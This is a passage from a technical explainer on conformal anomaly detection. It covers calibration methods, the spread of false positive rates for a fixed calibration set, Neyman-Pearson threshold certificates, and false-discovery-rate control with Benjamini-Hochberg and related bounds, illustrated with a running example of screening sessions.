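Angelopoulos and colleagues relate this use of ranks to statistical work of the 1940s. They date the earliest form of conformal prediction to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject in 2005. The aim of conformal prediction was to attach error rates to predictions. For a new patient, for example, the method computes a p-value for every possible diagnosis and reports all those with a p-value above α.

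Laxhammar and Falkman introduced the term "conformal anomaly detection" in 2010 and used the method to look for unusual vessel tracks at sea, according to *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2024).

### Trading data against computation

The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, needs no separate calibration set. It adds the new sample to the benign ones, fits the detector on all n + 1 samples and ranks the new sample among them. The proof still works if the order of the training data doesn't affect the fit, because all the samples then play the same role in training. But every new sample requires a new fit, which would mean a million fits a day in the running example. The split method described above, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, requires only one fit, but it can't train the detector on the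 samples it uses for calibration.

Cross-validation is a compromise that uses all n benign samples for both training and calibration. An engineer divides the samples into, for example, ten parts and fits ten detectors, each on nine of the parts. Each benign sample gets its calibration score from the one detector that did not train on it. A new sample gets a score from each of the ten detectors, and the formula compares each calibration score with the new sample's score from the same detector. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with n detectors that each omit a single sample. A bootstrap version fits perhaps 100 detectors on random resamples of the data and scores each benign sample with the detectors whose resamples omit it, about 37% of them.

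These versions lose the exact guarantee because the new sample is not interchangeable with the benign ones. Each benign sample helps train detectors that score other benign samples, while the new sample trains none. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe the results as approximations and tested the methods on eight benchmark datasets. In each of 25 repeats per dataset, they drew half of the benign samples for training and calibration, and the split method had to divide that half between the two. They then ran each method on 100 test sets in which about 10% of samples were anomalies. They chose alarms with a procedure that aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among all alarms below 10%. The table gives the average detection rates for the isolation forest. Hennhöfer and Preisach tried leave-one-out only on the four smallest datasets because it takes so much computation.

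| Dataset | Samples | Split | Cross-validation, ten parts | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 223 | 2.7% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| WDBC | 367 | 23.2% | 22.0% | 32.5% |
| Breast | 683 | 22.0% | 56.1% | 57.4% |
| Musk | 3,062 | 8.1% | 0.3% | not run |
| Thyroid | 3,772 | 54.4% | 58.2% | not run |
| Satellite | 6,435 | 39.4% | 38.9% | not run |
| Mammography | 11,183 | 3.6% | 4.9% | not run |

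The large gains are all on small datasets, where splitting leaves few calibration scores and so makes the p-values coarse. On the larger datasets, cross-validation made little difference, except on Musk, where it did worse. The results also varied a lot around their averages. On WBC, the leave-one-out rate had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points between repeats.

The choice of detector could matter more than the choice of method. On Ionosphere, every method found less than 4% of the anomalies with the isolation forest, though the share of false alarms stayed within its limit. With a detector based on distances to nearest neighbours, leave-one-out found 27.5% of the anomalies.

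False alarms stayed close to or below the 10% limit in nearly all the tests. The clear exception was a bootstrap variant that needs less computation because it scores new samples with a single detector fitted on all the data. With a third type of detector, its false alarms on Musk averaged 18.9% of all alarms. For a service like the one in the running example, which has plenty of benign sessions to set aside, the split method loses little detection power and keeps the exact guarantee.

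## What the guarantee means for one fixed calibration set

The proof of conformal validity assumes that the calibration set is random, like the new sample. It therefore limits the average FPR over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, a guarantee statisticians call marginal validity. But an operator draws one set and may use it for months. If that set's top scores happen to be low, the threshold will be low too, and the detector will raise too many false alarms every day.

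The earlier calibration set had 19 sessions, and a cut-off of 10% put the threshold at the second-highest score. Over many such sets, the FPR averages 10%, but in about 8% of them it is above 20%. A team with one of those sets gets more than twice the false alarms it planned for.

### How far the realised rate can stray

Let ℓ be α(n + 1) rounded down, so the threshold is the ℓ-th highest calibration score. If the benign samples are independent draws from one distribution and no two scores tie, the FPR for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk.

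This Beta distribution comes from how benign samples rank by score. Let u be the share of all benign samples that score higher than a given benign sample. One benign sample in a hundred is in the top 1% and one in ten is in the top 10%, so u is uniform between 0 and 1. A higher score means a smaller u, so the u of the ℓ-th highest of n calibration scores is the ℓ-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. This u is also the FPR of a threshold placed at that score. The ℓ-th smallest of n uniform numbers has exactly this Beta distribution, so the FPR does too, whatever the detector or type of data.

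The distribution has a mean of ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean, while the tail of the distribution determines how often an operator gets a bad calibration set. When α(n + 1) is a whole number, the standard deviation divided by the mean is

√( (1 − α) / (α(n + 2)) ) ≈ 1 / √(nα)

The relative error therefore depends on nα, which is roughly the number of calibration scores above the threshold. Even a very large calibration set can have only a few scores above it. The next table shows the effect for 99,999 calibration samples.

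| Cut-off α | ℓ | Expected false alarms per million benign samples | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,490 to 10,520 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 841 to 1,170 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 54 to 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 to 30 |

Suppose the team in the running example chooses a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. It expects 100 false alarms a day, but 1 calibration set in 20 would give it more than 157, and another 1 in 20 would give it fewer than 54. Too few false alarms is also a problem, because the threshold is then higher than the team intended and the detector misses more anomalies. If the team instead chose 1 in 5,000, to match the expected number of false alarms to its review budget of 200, it would have a 47% chance of averaging more than 200 a day.

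The calibration error persists until the team recalibrates. Chance also makes the number of false alarms vary from day to day, by about 10 around an average of 100 if sessions are independent. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) combines the two sources of variation in a beta-binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution whose rate is drawn from a Beta distribution. Averaging over 30 days reduces the effect of the daily variation to less than 2 alarms a day, but it doesn't reduce the calibration error, which has a standard deviation of about 32 alarms a day.

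Live alarm counts can reveal such an error. Nearly all alarms at this cut-off are false, so a team that expects 100 a day and gets about 150 every day for a week knows that its FPR is too high. The team can't tell from the count alone whether the calibration set was unlucky or the traffic has changed.

The beta-binomial distribution is also useful for testing software. An engineer can draw many random calibration sets from a stock of benign samples, measure the error rate on the remaining samples each time, and compare the average with one simulated from the distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that a poor match probably means a mistake in the implementation.

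Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of the error rate over a finite batch of future samples, assuming only that the data are exchangeable. Guarantees for one given calibration set require a stronger assumption, and Bates and colleagues assume independent samples. This assumption can fail because sessions from the same user are often alike. If each user contributed 20 nearly identical sessions, 99,999 sessions would carry about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. At a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the relative spread of the error rate would then be about 45% instead of 10%.

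*Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that adding a random number to each p-value, as in the method for breaking ties, fills the gaps between the possible p-values but leaves the uncertainty from calibration in place.

### P-values for the calibration set in use

Bates and colleagues proposed p-values with a stronger property, calibration-conditional validity. The operator chooses δ, the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration set is one for which a new benign sample satisfies

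P(p ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1

The method starts from the ordinary conformal p-value, which is always i/(n + 1) for some whole number i, and replaces it with a larger number b_i. The numbers b_1 to b_n must increase with i and be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers is at most b_i for every i from 1 to n.

This works because a benign sample gets an ordinary p-value of i/(n + 1) or less with probability equal to the i-th smallest of the n uniform numbers. If that number is at most b_i, the sample gets a corrected p-value of b_i or less with probability at most b_i, as validity requires. All n conditions hold at once, so the operator may use any cut-off, including one chosen after seeing the results.

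Several sequences b_i meet the condition, and they differ most for small p-values, which are the ones that raise alarms. The simplest uses the DKWM inequality, named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer, Wolfowitz and Massart, and adds the same amount everywhere:

b_i = i/n + √( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

(All logarithms here are natural, and b_i is never more than 1.) A fixed addition hardly matters for a p-value of 0.5 but overwhelms one of 0.001. Bates and colleagues therefore recommend a sequence from a generalised form of the Simes inequality, which stays low for small i and lets the large p-values rise towards 1:

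b_i = 1 − [ δ × Π_j (n + 1 − i − j) / (n − j) ]^(2/n), where j runs from 0 to n/2 − 1

For i = 1, every factor in the product is 1, so b_1 = 1 − δ^(2/n), or about 2 log(1/δ)/n. A third sequence, derived from the behaviour of very large samples, adds an amount that grows with the standard error of each p-value, but its guarantee is only approximate for finite n. The table applies the three formulas to n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the values in Bates and colleagues' example.

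| Ordinary p-value | Simes | Large-sample | DKWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
| 0.100 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.139 |

(Bates and colleagues say that the DKWM bound raises the smallest p-value above 0.1, but their formula gives 0.04.)

The Simes correction works well for small p-values but still loses power for larger ones. For a single test with a very large calibration set, a cut-off of α on Simes-corrected p-values gives no more power than a cut-off of 0.75α on ordinary ones. The large-sample correction loses almost no power in that case.

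Bates and colleagues combined the two in a Monte Carlo correction, which takes the lower of the Simes value and an adjustable version of the large-sample value. They simulate many sets of n uniform numbers and tune the adjustable part until the combined sequence meets the condition in a fraction 1 − δ of the sets. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this takes a few seconds on a personal computer. The result is indistinguishable from Simes for the smallest p-values and close to the large-sample correction for the others.

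The same calculation can produce a curve of upper limits on the FPR, one for every threshold on the raw score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the whole curve lies above the true FPR, so an operator who prefers scores to p-values can look up the limit for any threshold.

### Detection and false alarms on real data

To measure the practical difference, Bates and colleagues simulated many practitioners, each with a separate random split of the same data. They used seven public datasets, including the card payments, and gave each practitioner an isolation forest and at most 2,000 calibration samples. Each practitioner then screened 100 test sets containing 10% anomalies.

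They chose alarms with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which picks a p-value cut-off from a whole batch. It is designed to keep the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, below a target, here 20%. Each practitioner's FDR was the average share of false alarms over the 100 test sets. The conditional p-values used the Monte Carlo correction with δ = 0.1, so about 90% of practitioners should have met the target.

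| Dataset | FDR, 90th percentile: ordinary | FDR, 90th percentile: conditional | Mean detection rate: ordinary | Mean detection rate: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Cover | 29.7% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
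| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over practitioners, the FDR with ordinary p-values was below the 20% target on every dataset except Digits, where it was 20.2%. On the card payments, the mean FDR was 19.1%, but one practitioner in ten had an FDR of 22.8% or more. The correction lowered the mean to 16.2% and the 90th percentile to 20.2%, but it also reduced detection by about 7 percentage points. An operator could reasonably decide that the lower FDR isn't worth the missed anomalies.

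The correction removed more than three quarters of the detections on Digits but almost none on Shuttle, where the detector found nearly every anomaly. It raises the smallest p-values by the largest proportion, so it removes the largest share of detections when a procedure raises few alarms and has to use a very low cut-off.

The correction often reduced detection less when Bates and colleagues asked only which batches of samples contained anomalies, with a target FDR of 10%. On the card payments, it reduced the share of anomalous batches detected from 98.1% to 97.3%, and the 90th percentile of the FDR from 12.6% to 9.4%. On Mammography, however, it reduced detection from 59.9% to 33.4%.

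Hennhöfer and colleagues include the Simes, Monte Carlo and large-sample corrections in their package. When they tested these on the Shuttle data with bootstrap calibration, the corrections again lowered the FDR in the unlucky trials but also lowered the detection rate.

These tests are much easier than the running example. With 10% anomalies, the procedure could allow an FPR of roughly 2% on the card payments, which left dozens of calibration scores above the threshold. Rarer anomalies would require a lower FPR, which would leave fewer calibration scores above the threshold and increase both the uncertainty and the loss from correcting for it.

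### A certificate for a single threshold

A team that has already fixed α and will use only one threshold does not need a guarantee for every cut-off. It can use a less conservative method that still gives a guarantee for its own calibration set. The method comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to miss as few anomalies as possible while keeping the FPR below a limit.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, first showed that a threshold can meet an FPR limit on the benign samples used to set it and still exceed that limit on new data. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 samples each, about half of them benign. In each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that at most 5% of the benign samples exceeded. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, and cross-validation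 did no better. The conformal threshold has a similar weakness because it limits only the average FPR over all possible calibration sets. With 99,999 calibration samples and a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the true FPR exceeds the cut-off for 46% of calibration sets.

The remedy is to move the threshold up the list of calibration scores. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all benign samples exceeds. Each calibration score has a chance α of lying above t. A threshold at the ℓ-th highest calibration score has too high an FPR only if it lies below t, which means that fewer than ℓ calibration scores lie above t. The chance of this is a binomial sum:

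P(FPR > α) = Σ_j C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), where j runs from 0 to ℓ − 1

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. The operator takes the largest ℓ for which the sum is at most δ. If scores can tie, the sum is an upper limit on the chance of failure, so the guarantee still holds.

The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score. For ℓ = 1, the sum reduces to (1 − α)^n, the chance that no calibration score lies above t. If even this exceeds δ, no calibration score can serve as the threshold, so the method requires

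n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

| Limit on the FPR, α | Benign samples needed for δ = 0.05 | Benign samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

For small α, the requirement is about 3/α samples at 95% confidence and 4.6/α at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more samples, while halving the FPR limit α doubles the number. Tong and colleagues give two examples with the answers interchanged. The correct minimum is 29 samples for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 45 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the requirement applies only to the samples that set the threshold, whatever the size of the training set. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to classifiers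 for data in multi-dimensional arrays.

A calibration set of the minimum size gives a valid threshold but usually a very strict one. With 29,956 samples and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the team would have to use the highest calibration score as the threshold and would average about 33 false alarms per million benign sessions, a third of the limit. With 99,999 samples it could use the fifth-highest score, for an average of 50 per million, and with 999,999 samples the 84th-highest, for an average of 84. More calibration data lets the team set a lower threshold and catch more anomalies under the same guarantee.

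When the certificate fails, the FPR usually exceeds the certified limit by a small margin. With the threshold set at the fifth-highest of 99,999 calibration scores, the FPR exceeds 100 per million for fewer than 5% of calibration sets and 116 per million for 1%.

The single threshold also lets us compare how high a score must be to raise an alarm under each guarantee. For the same 99,999 samples, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and δ = 0.1, the ordinary conformal threshold is the tenth-highest score. The single-threshold certificate requires the sixth-highest, and the Simes correction the fourth-highest. The DKWM correction raises even the smallest p-value to about 0.004, so no session could raise an alarm.

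### Choosing between the guarantees

The marginal guarantee suits operators who average over many calibration sets. A team that calibrates every day on a fresh set of 99,999 independent sessions gets a different error each day. At a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, the relative spread of its average FPR over 30 days is about 6%, compared with 32% for a team that keeps one set. A supplier with hundreds of clients, each with its own calibration set, also averages over many sets, but each client relies on only one. The marginal guarantee is also good enough for a single set when hundreds of its scores lie above the threshold, because the realised FPR is then unlikely to be far from its average.

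The single-threshold certificate is the better choice for a team that sets one threshold and keeps it for months, especially if the team has promised someone an upper limit on false alarms. The team must fix α and δ before it looks at the calibration scores. If it computes certificates for several values of α and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold, the chance that this certificate is wrong can exceed δ.

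Calibration-conditional p-values let the cut-off change over time or depend on the day's results. When that flexibility is needed, they are worth using even though they are more conservative. They also suit procedures that assume independent p-values. Ordinary conformal p-values for different sessions are dependent because they share a calibration set, but once that set is fixed, the p-values of independent sessions are independent.

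All three guarantees concern rates, but a reviewer may care more about the alarms actually raised. Even if the FDR is 10%, far more than 10% of one day's alarms can be false. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper limit on the share of false alarms among those raised. The method simulates the ranks that benign test samples would take among the calibration scores, which requires no knowledge of the data or the detector. The limit holds at every threshold at once with a chosen confidence, so a team can look at the day's results before deciding how far down the list to review. In the paper's experiments, it was considerably tighter than earlier limits based on DKWM-type inequalities.

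## Error rates when many samples are tested

A cut-off on one p-value limits the chance of a false alarm on one benign sample, but the team in the running example screens a million sessions a day. Even a cut-off of 1 in 10,000 gives it about 100 false alarms. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem. They judge a batch of m samples by R, the number of alarms in it, and V, the number of those alarms that are false. An operator can set a target for these numbers in four ways:

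| Target | Definition | Example of a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false alarms | Average of V | At most 100 false alarms a day on average |
| Family-wise error rate | Chance that V is at least 1 | No false alarms at all on 95% of days |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Average of V/R | At most 10% of a day's alarms are false, averaged over many days |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V/R in the batch at hand | With 90% confidence, at most 30% of today's alarms are false |

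(V/R counts as zero if there are no alarms.)

The expected number of false alarms is the easiest error measure to control. When m samples are tested, a p-value cut-off of α keeps it at or below mα, even if the p-values depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Managers can use this number to plan staffing, but it doesn't show what share of the alarms will be true.

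The family-wise error rate is much stricter. The Bonferroni correction keeps it below δ by raising an alarm only if p ≤ δ/m. Each benign sample then has at most a δ/m chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm is no more than the sum of these chances, which is at most δ. For a million sessions and δ = 5%, the cut-off is 1 in 20 million. A conformal p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), so a team with 99,999 calibration sessions could never raise an alarm. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, describe the same limit for prediction intervals, which can become infinitely wide once m exceeds δ(n + 1), or 5,000 sessions with this calibration set.

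Such a strict rule makes sense if every alarm automatically closes a customer's account. A team that can review 200 sessions a day can tolerate some false alarms, as long as they don't crowd out the true ones. Ten false alarms are a serious problem on a list of 12 and a minor one on a list of 500. The FDR and the FDP reflect this because they divide false alarms by all alarms.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

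Benjamini and Hochberg proposed the best-known method for controlling the FDR in 1995. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) takes a batch of p-values and a target q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m, for every k from 1 to m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below kq/m.
4. Raise an alarm on the k samples with the smallest p-values, or on none if no k qualifies.

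Suppose a batch has ten sessions and q = 10%, so kq/m is 0.01 times k.

| k | k-th smallest p-value | kq/m | At or below kq/m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.710 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.940 | 0.10 | No |

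The largest k that qualifies is 5, so BH raises alarms for the five sessions with the smallest p-values. The third session is included even though its p-value is above its own limit, because only the largest qualifying k determines the number of alarms. The Bonferroni correction at 10% would use a cut-off of 0.01 and raise two alarms. A plain cut-off of 0.10 would raise six.

The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure estimates the share of alarms that are false and picks the highest p-value cut-off at which this estimate is no more than q, the target false discovery rate. For example, if ten sessions were all benign, a cut-off of 0.05 would produce 0.5 false alarms on average. If five of the ten raise alarms, the estimated share of false alarms is 0.5/5, or 10%.

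With conformal p-values, an operator can do the same calculation directly on the scores. For a threshold s, the estimate is

m/(n + 1) × (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (number of test scores ≥ s)

and the operator uses the lowest threshold at which it is at most q. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, point out that this shortcut gives the same alarms as BH.

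If the p-values are independent, a short proof shows that BH controls the FDR. For any benign sample, let K be the number of alarms BH would raise if that sample's p-value were zero. K depends only on the other samples. If the sample raises an alarm, the actual number of alarms is also K, because lowering a p-value that is already below the cut-off doesn't change the number of alarms. So the sample raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most Kq/m. This happens with probability at most Kq/m and adds 1/K to the FDP. The two Ks cancel, so each benign sample adds at most q/m to the FDR. With m₀ benign samples in the batch, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, the target times the benign share.

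The BH cut-off rises with the number of clear anomalies in the batch. If 5 of the 10 anomalies in the running example score far above almost every benign session, BH with q = 10% uses a cut-off of about 5 in 10 million and raises about half a false alarm a day. P-values that small require about two million calibration sessions. On a day when an attack produces 500 such anomalies, the cut-off rises to about 56 in a million, and the team gets roughly 56 false alarms along with the 500 true ones.

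Under BH, whether a session raises an alarm depends on what else is in the batch, so one session can raise an alarm while an identical session the next day does not. BH also can't raise any alarms until the whole batch is in, so a team that wants alarms as sessions end needs a sequential method. A list of five or six alarms leaves most of the 200 reviews unused, which is a reason to consider a workload target instead.

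### Precision and batches without alarms

In a batch with at least one alarm, precision is one minus the FDP. If 9 of 60 alarms are false, the FDP is 15% and precision is 85%. When the FDR is 10%, the average precision across batches with alarms can be below 90%, because the FDR also averages in batches without alarms, whose FDP is set to zero by convention.

When a batch has no alarms, R is zero and V/R is undefined, so the definition sets the FDP to zero. This is reasonable because nobody wasted time on a false alarm, but it means that batches without alarms lower the FDR. If nine batches in ten have no alarms and every alarm in the tenth is false, the FDR is 10%, even though the precision of the alarms that people review is zero.

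When there are no anomalies, every alarm is false, so the false discovery proportion is 1 if there are any alarms and 0 otherwise. The false discovery rate therefore equals the family-wise error rate, and Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 10% raises false alarms on up to 10% of days without anomalies.

Batch size therefore matters a great deal when anomalies are rare. Suppose the team splits its million sessions into 1,000 batches of 1,000 and runs BH on each at q = 10%, with 9,999 calibration sessions. At least 990 of the batches contain no anomaly, and each of these has a 10% chance of producing at least one false alarm. On average, then, at least 99 batches a day produce a false alarm. Even if the detector finds all 10 anomalies, more than 90% of the day's alarms are false, although the FDR is at most 10% in every batch. Running BH once on the whole day avoids this because the FDR is then controlled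 across all the day's alarms together.

The precision in the earlier sections came from total counts, such as 8 true alarms among 1,008. This is the share of true alarms a reviewer sees over a long period. It gives a batch with 50 alarms 50 times the weight of a batch with one, whereas the FDR gives every batch the same weight.

### Why conformal p-values depend on each other

The proof for BH assumed independent p-values, but all the conformal p-values in a batch share one calibration set. Gazin and colleagues showed that the p-values of benign samples have the same joint distribution as draws from a Pólya urn. The urn starts with n + 1 balls of different colours, one for each possible p-value, and each drawn ball is put back with another of the same colour. With 19 calibration scores, the first benign session has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring above all of them and getting p = 0.05. If it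 does, the chance for the second session rises to 2 in 21, because the first result suggests that the highest calibration score is rather low. As long as the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the distribution depends only on n and m, not on the detector or the data.

Bates and colleagues showed that the correlation between any two benign p-values is 1/(n + 2). The correlation stays the same after any transformation of the p-values, such as taking logarithms or recording only whether each is below a cut-off. With 99,999 calibration sessions, it is only about 1 in 100,000. But a million test sessions form about 500 billion pairs, and together their correlations multiply the variance of a total over the sessions by roughly 1 + m/n, which is 11 here. This extra variance comes from the calibration error described in the previous section.

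For BH, the direction of the dependence is what counts. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have a property called positive regression dependence on a subset, the subset being the benign samples. To define it, call a set A of possible p-value lists increasing if raising any p-value in a list never takes the list out of A. An example is the set of lists in which at least five p-values exceed 0.2. The property requires that for every benign sample i and every increasing set A,

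P(the list of p-values is in A | p_i = x)

never decreases as x increases. Roughly, finding out that one benign sample has a large p-value never makes it less likely that the others are large too. The proof assumes that the benign test samples are independent of each other and of the calibration data. It also assumes that scores don't tie, though a modified p-value removes that condition.

Benjamini and Yekutieli had already shown in 2001 that BH still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence, with the same limit of q × m₀/m. Part of the intuition is that positive dependence makes false alarms cluster. Because the FDP can never exceed 1, 20 false alarms in one bad batch raise the average FDP less than one in each of 20 otherwise quiet batches. Later work found that this limit is almost exact for conformal p-values. In the running example, 99.999% of samples are benign, so a target of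 10% gives an FDR of just under 10% if the calibration set is large enough.

The result applies to the split method, which uses one detector and a separate calibration set. Marandon and colleagues note that p-values from full conformal prediction or cross-validation generally lack the property, so it is unclear whether BH controls the FDR for them.

### Storey's correction

If only 60% of a batch is benign, BH with a target of 10% has an FDR of 6% at most. It is stricter than the operator asked for and misses anomalies as a result. An operator who knew the benign share could run BH at q divided by that share. Storey's correction estimates the share from the p-values themselves:

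estimated benign share = (1 + number of p-values > λ) / (m(1 − λ))

The operator fixes λ in advance, often at 0.5. Benign p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half are above 0.5, while anomalies should mostly have small p-values. In the batch of ten sessions, two p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate is 3/5, or 60%. BH then runs at 0.10/0.6, or 16.7%. The limit for the sixth p-value rises from 0.06 to 0.10, so the session with p = 0.083 also raises an alarm.

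This correction fails for some positively dependent p-values, but Bates and colleagues proved that it works for conformal p-values, provided λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

When anomalies are very rare, correcting for the benign share gains almost nothing. In the running example, an operator who knew that share exactly could raise q only from 10% to 10.0001%. The estimate is too imprecise to achieve even this, because with 99,999 calibration sessions and λ = 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.3 percentage points, over 300 times the share of anomalies. On many days the estimate would be above 100%, and the correction would make BH slightly stricter.

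### Learning from the batch

A detector trained only on benign samples has no information about the anomalies in the current test batch. AdaDetect, a method by Marandon and colleagues, therefore includes the test batch in training. It splits the benign samples into two parts and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a mixture of the second part and the test batch. Each sample's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the mixture. Anomalies occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them high scores. In the paper's illustration, the benign samples are handwritten 4s and the anomalies are 9s. The second part of the benign samples then serves as the calibration set for BH. A detector normally shouldn't be trained on its own calibration data, but AdaDetect can do this because its training must give the same result however the samples in the mixture are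 shuffled. The classifier can't treat calibration samples differently from benign test samples, so their scores remain exchangeable, and the FDR guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. The method requires a new round of training for every batch, and ten anomalies among a million sessions would give the classifier very little to learn from.

### The share of false alarms in one batch

An FDR of 10% is an average over batches and over calibration sets. The earlier experiments on card payments showed how much the FDR can differ between calibration sets. The FDP also varies between batches, even when the calibration set is large enough that its error is negligible.

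If five anomalies stand out clearly each day, sessions are independent, and BH runs at q = 10%, about 55% of days have no false alarms. On the other 45%, at least a sixth of the alarms are false. The FDP averages 10% over all days, although a list this short can't have an FDP of exactly 10% on any single day.

Another weakness is that the operator has to choose q before seeing the results. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts with q at 5% and raises it in steps of 5 percentage points until the list contains at least 5% of the samples. The final q was often lower than the true FDP, so it understated the share of false alarms on the list.

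A high-probability bound on the FDP addresses both problems. R is visible, so the task is to limit V, the number of false alarms. Gazin and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, every cut-off t satisfies

FDP ≤ m(t + λ) / R

where λ is now a safety margin for chance variation. It depends on an effective sample size τ = nm/(n + m), which is smaller than both n and m, and satisfies

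λ = √( [log(1/δ) + log(1 + 2√(2π) τλ / √(n + m))] / (2τ) )

An operator can start with λ = 1 on the right-hand side and repeat the calculation until λ settles. For 1,000 calibration samples, 1,000 test samples and 90% confidence, λ is about 0.062, which adds 62 to the false alarms the operator has to allow for. At a cut-off of 0.05, the limit is 50 + 62 = 112 false alarms. If 200 samples raise an alarm, the operator can be 90% confident that no more than 56% of these alarms are false.

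The margin is the same at every cut-off, so it is far too large for the low cut-offs that rare anomalies require. In the running example with 99,999 calibration sessions, the margin λ is 0.0043, or 4,300 sessions out of a million. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 raises only about 105 alarms, so a limit of 4,400 false alarms is useless. Gazin and colleagues tested the bound on the Shuttle data at 80% confidence. It stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off, and AdaDetect-style learned scores gave both a lower FDP and a lower bound than an isolation forest.

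Song and colleagues obtain a better margin by simulation:

1. Draw n + m random numbers and compute the conformal p-values of the last m against the first n.
2. At each cut-off t, take the share of these p-values at or below t, subtract t, and divide by √(t(1 − t)). Record the largest result.
3. Repeat this many times and find the value T that a fraction 1 − δ of the results do not exceed.

The limit on the share of benign p-values at or below t is then t + T√(t(1 − t)), which falls towards zero as t does. Two refinements lower it further. First, if a list grows from 50 alarms to 60, the number of false alarms can't have grown by more than 10, so a good limit at one cut-off also improves the limits at higher ones. Second, the p-values of the whole batch give an upper limit on the number of benign samples in it, and this upper limit can replace m.

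A bound with a nominal confidence of 90% stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 96 of 100 runs of a simulation with 1,000 calibration samples and 1,000 test samples, of which 10% were anomalies. Song and colleagues also used the bound to select promising pairs of drugs and protein targets from a set of 30,060, where a false alarm is a pair that binds too weakly, and it held in 92 of 100 runs. Both results are consistent with the 90% guarantee.

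The method still needs adapting for very rare anomalies. In the simulation, step 2 used only cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99, because the ratio is erratic near 0 and 1. Below 0.01, the limit stayed at its value for 0.01, which is more than 10,000 false alarms for a million sessions. An operator can move the range down or consider only one cut-off. For a single cut-off of 1 in 10,000, with 99,999 calibration sessions, the limit at 90% confidence is about 145 false alarms a day. The refinements also take a number of steps proportional to m², which is a trillion for a million sessions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound for all cut-offs can be loose at the one BH selects.

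The 90% is an average over calibration sets, like the marginal guarantee for a single p-value. If a team uses the same calibration set all year, the bound may fail on most days or hardly ever.

### Detecting anomalies without naming them

A batch of samples can be unusual enough to raise an alarm even when no single sample is. For example, a fraud ring might make hundreds of payments that each look only slightly odd. A test for this combines the p-values of all the samples, and its null hypothesis is that the entire batch is benign.

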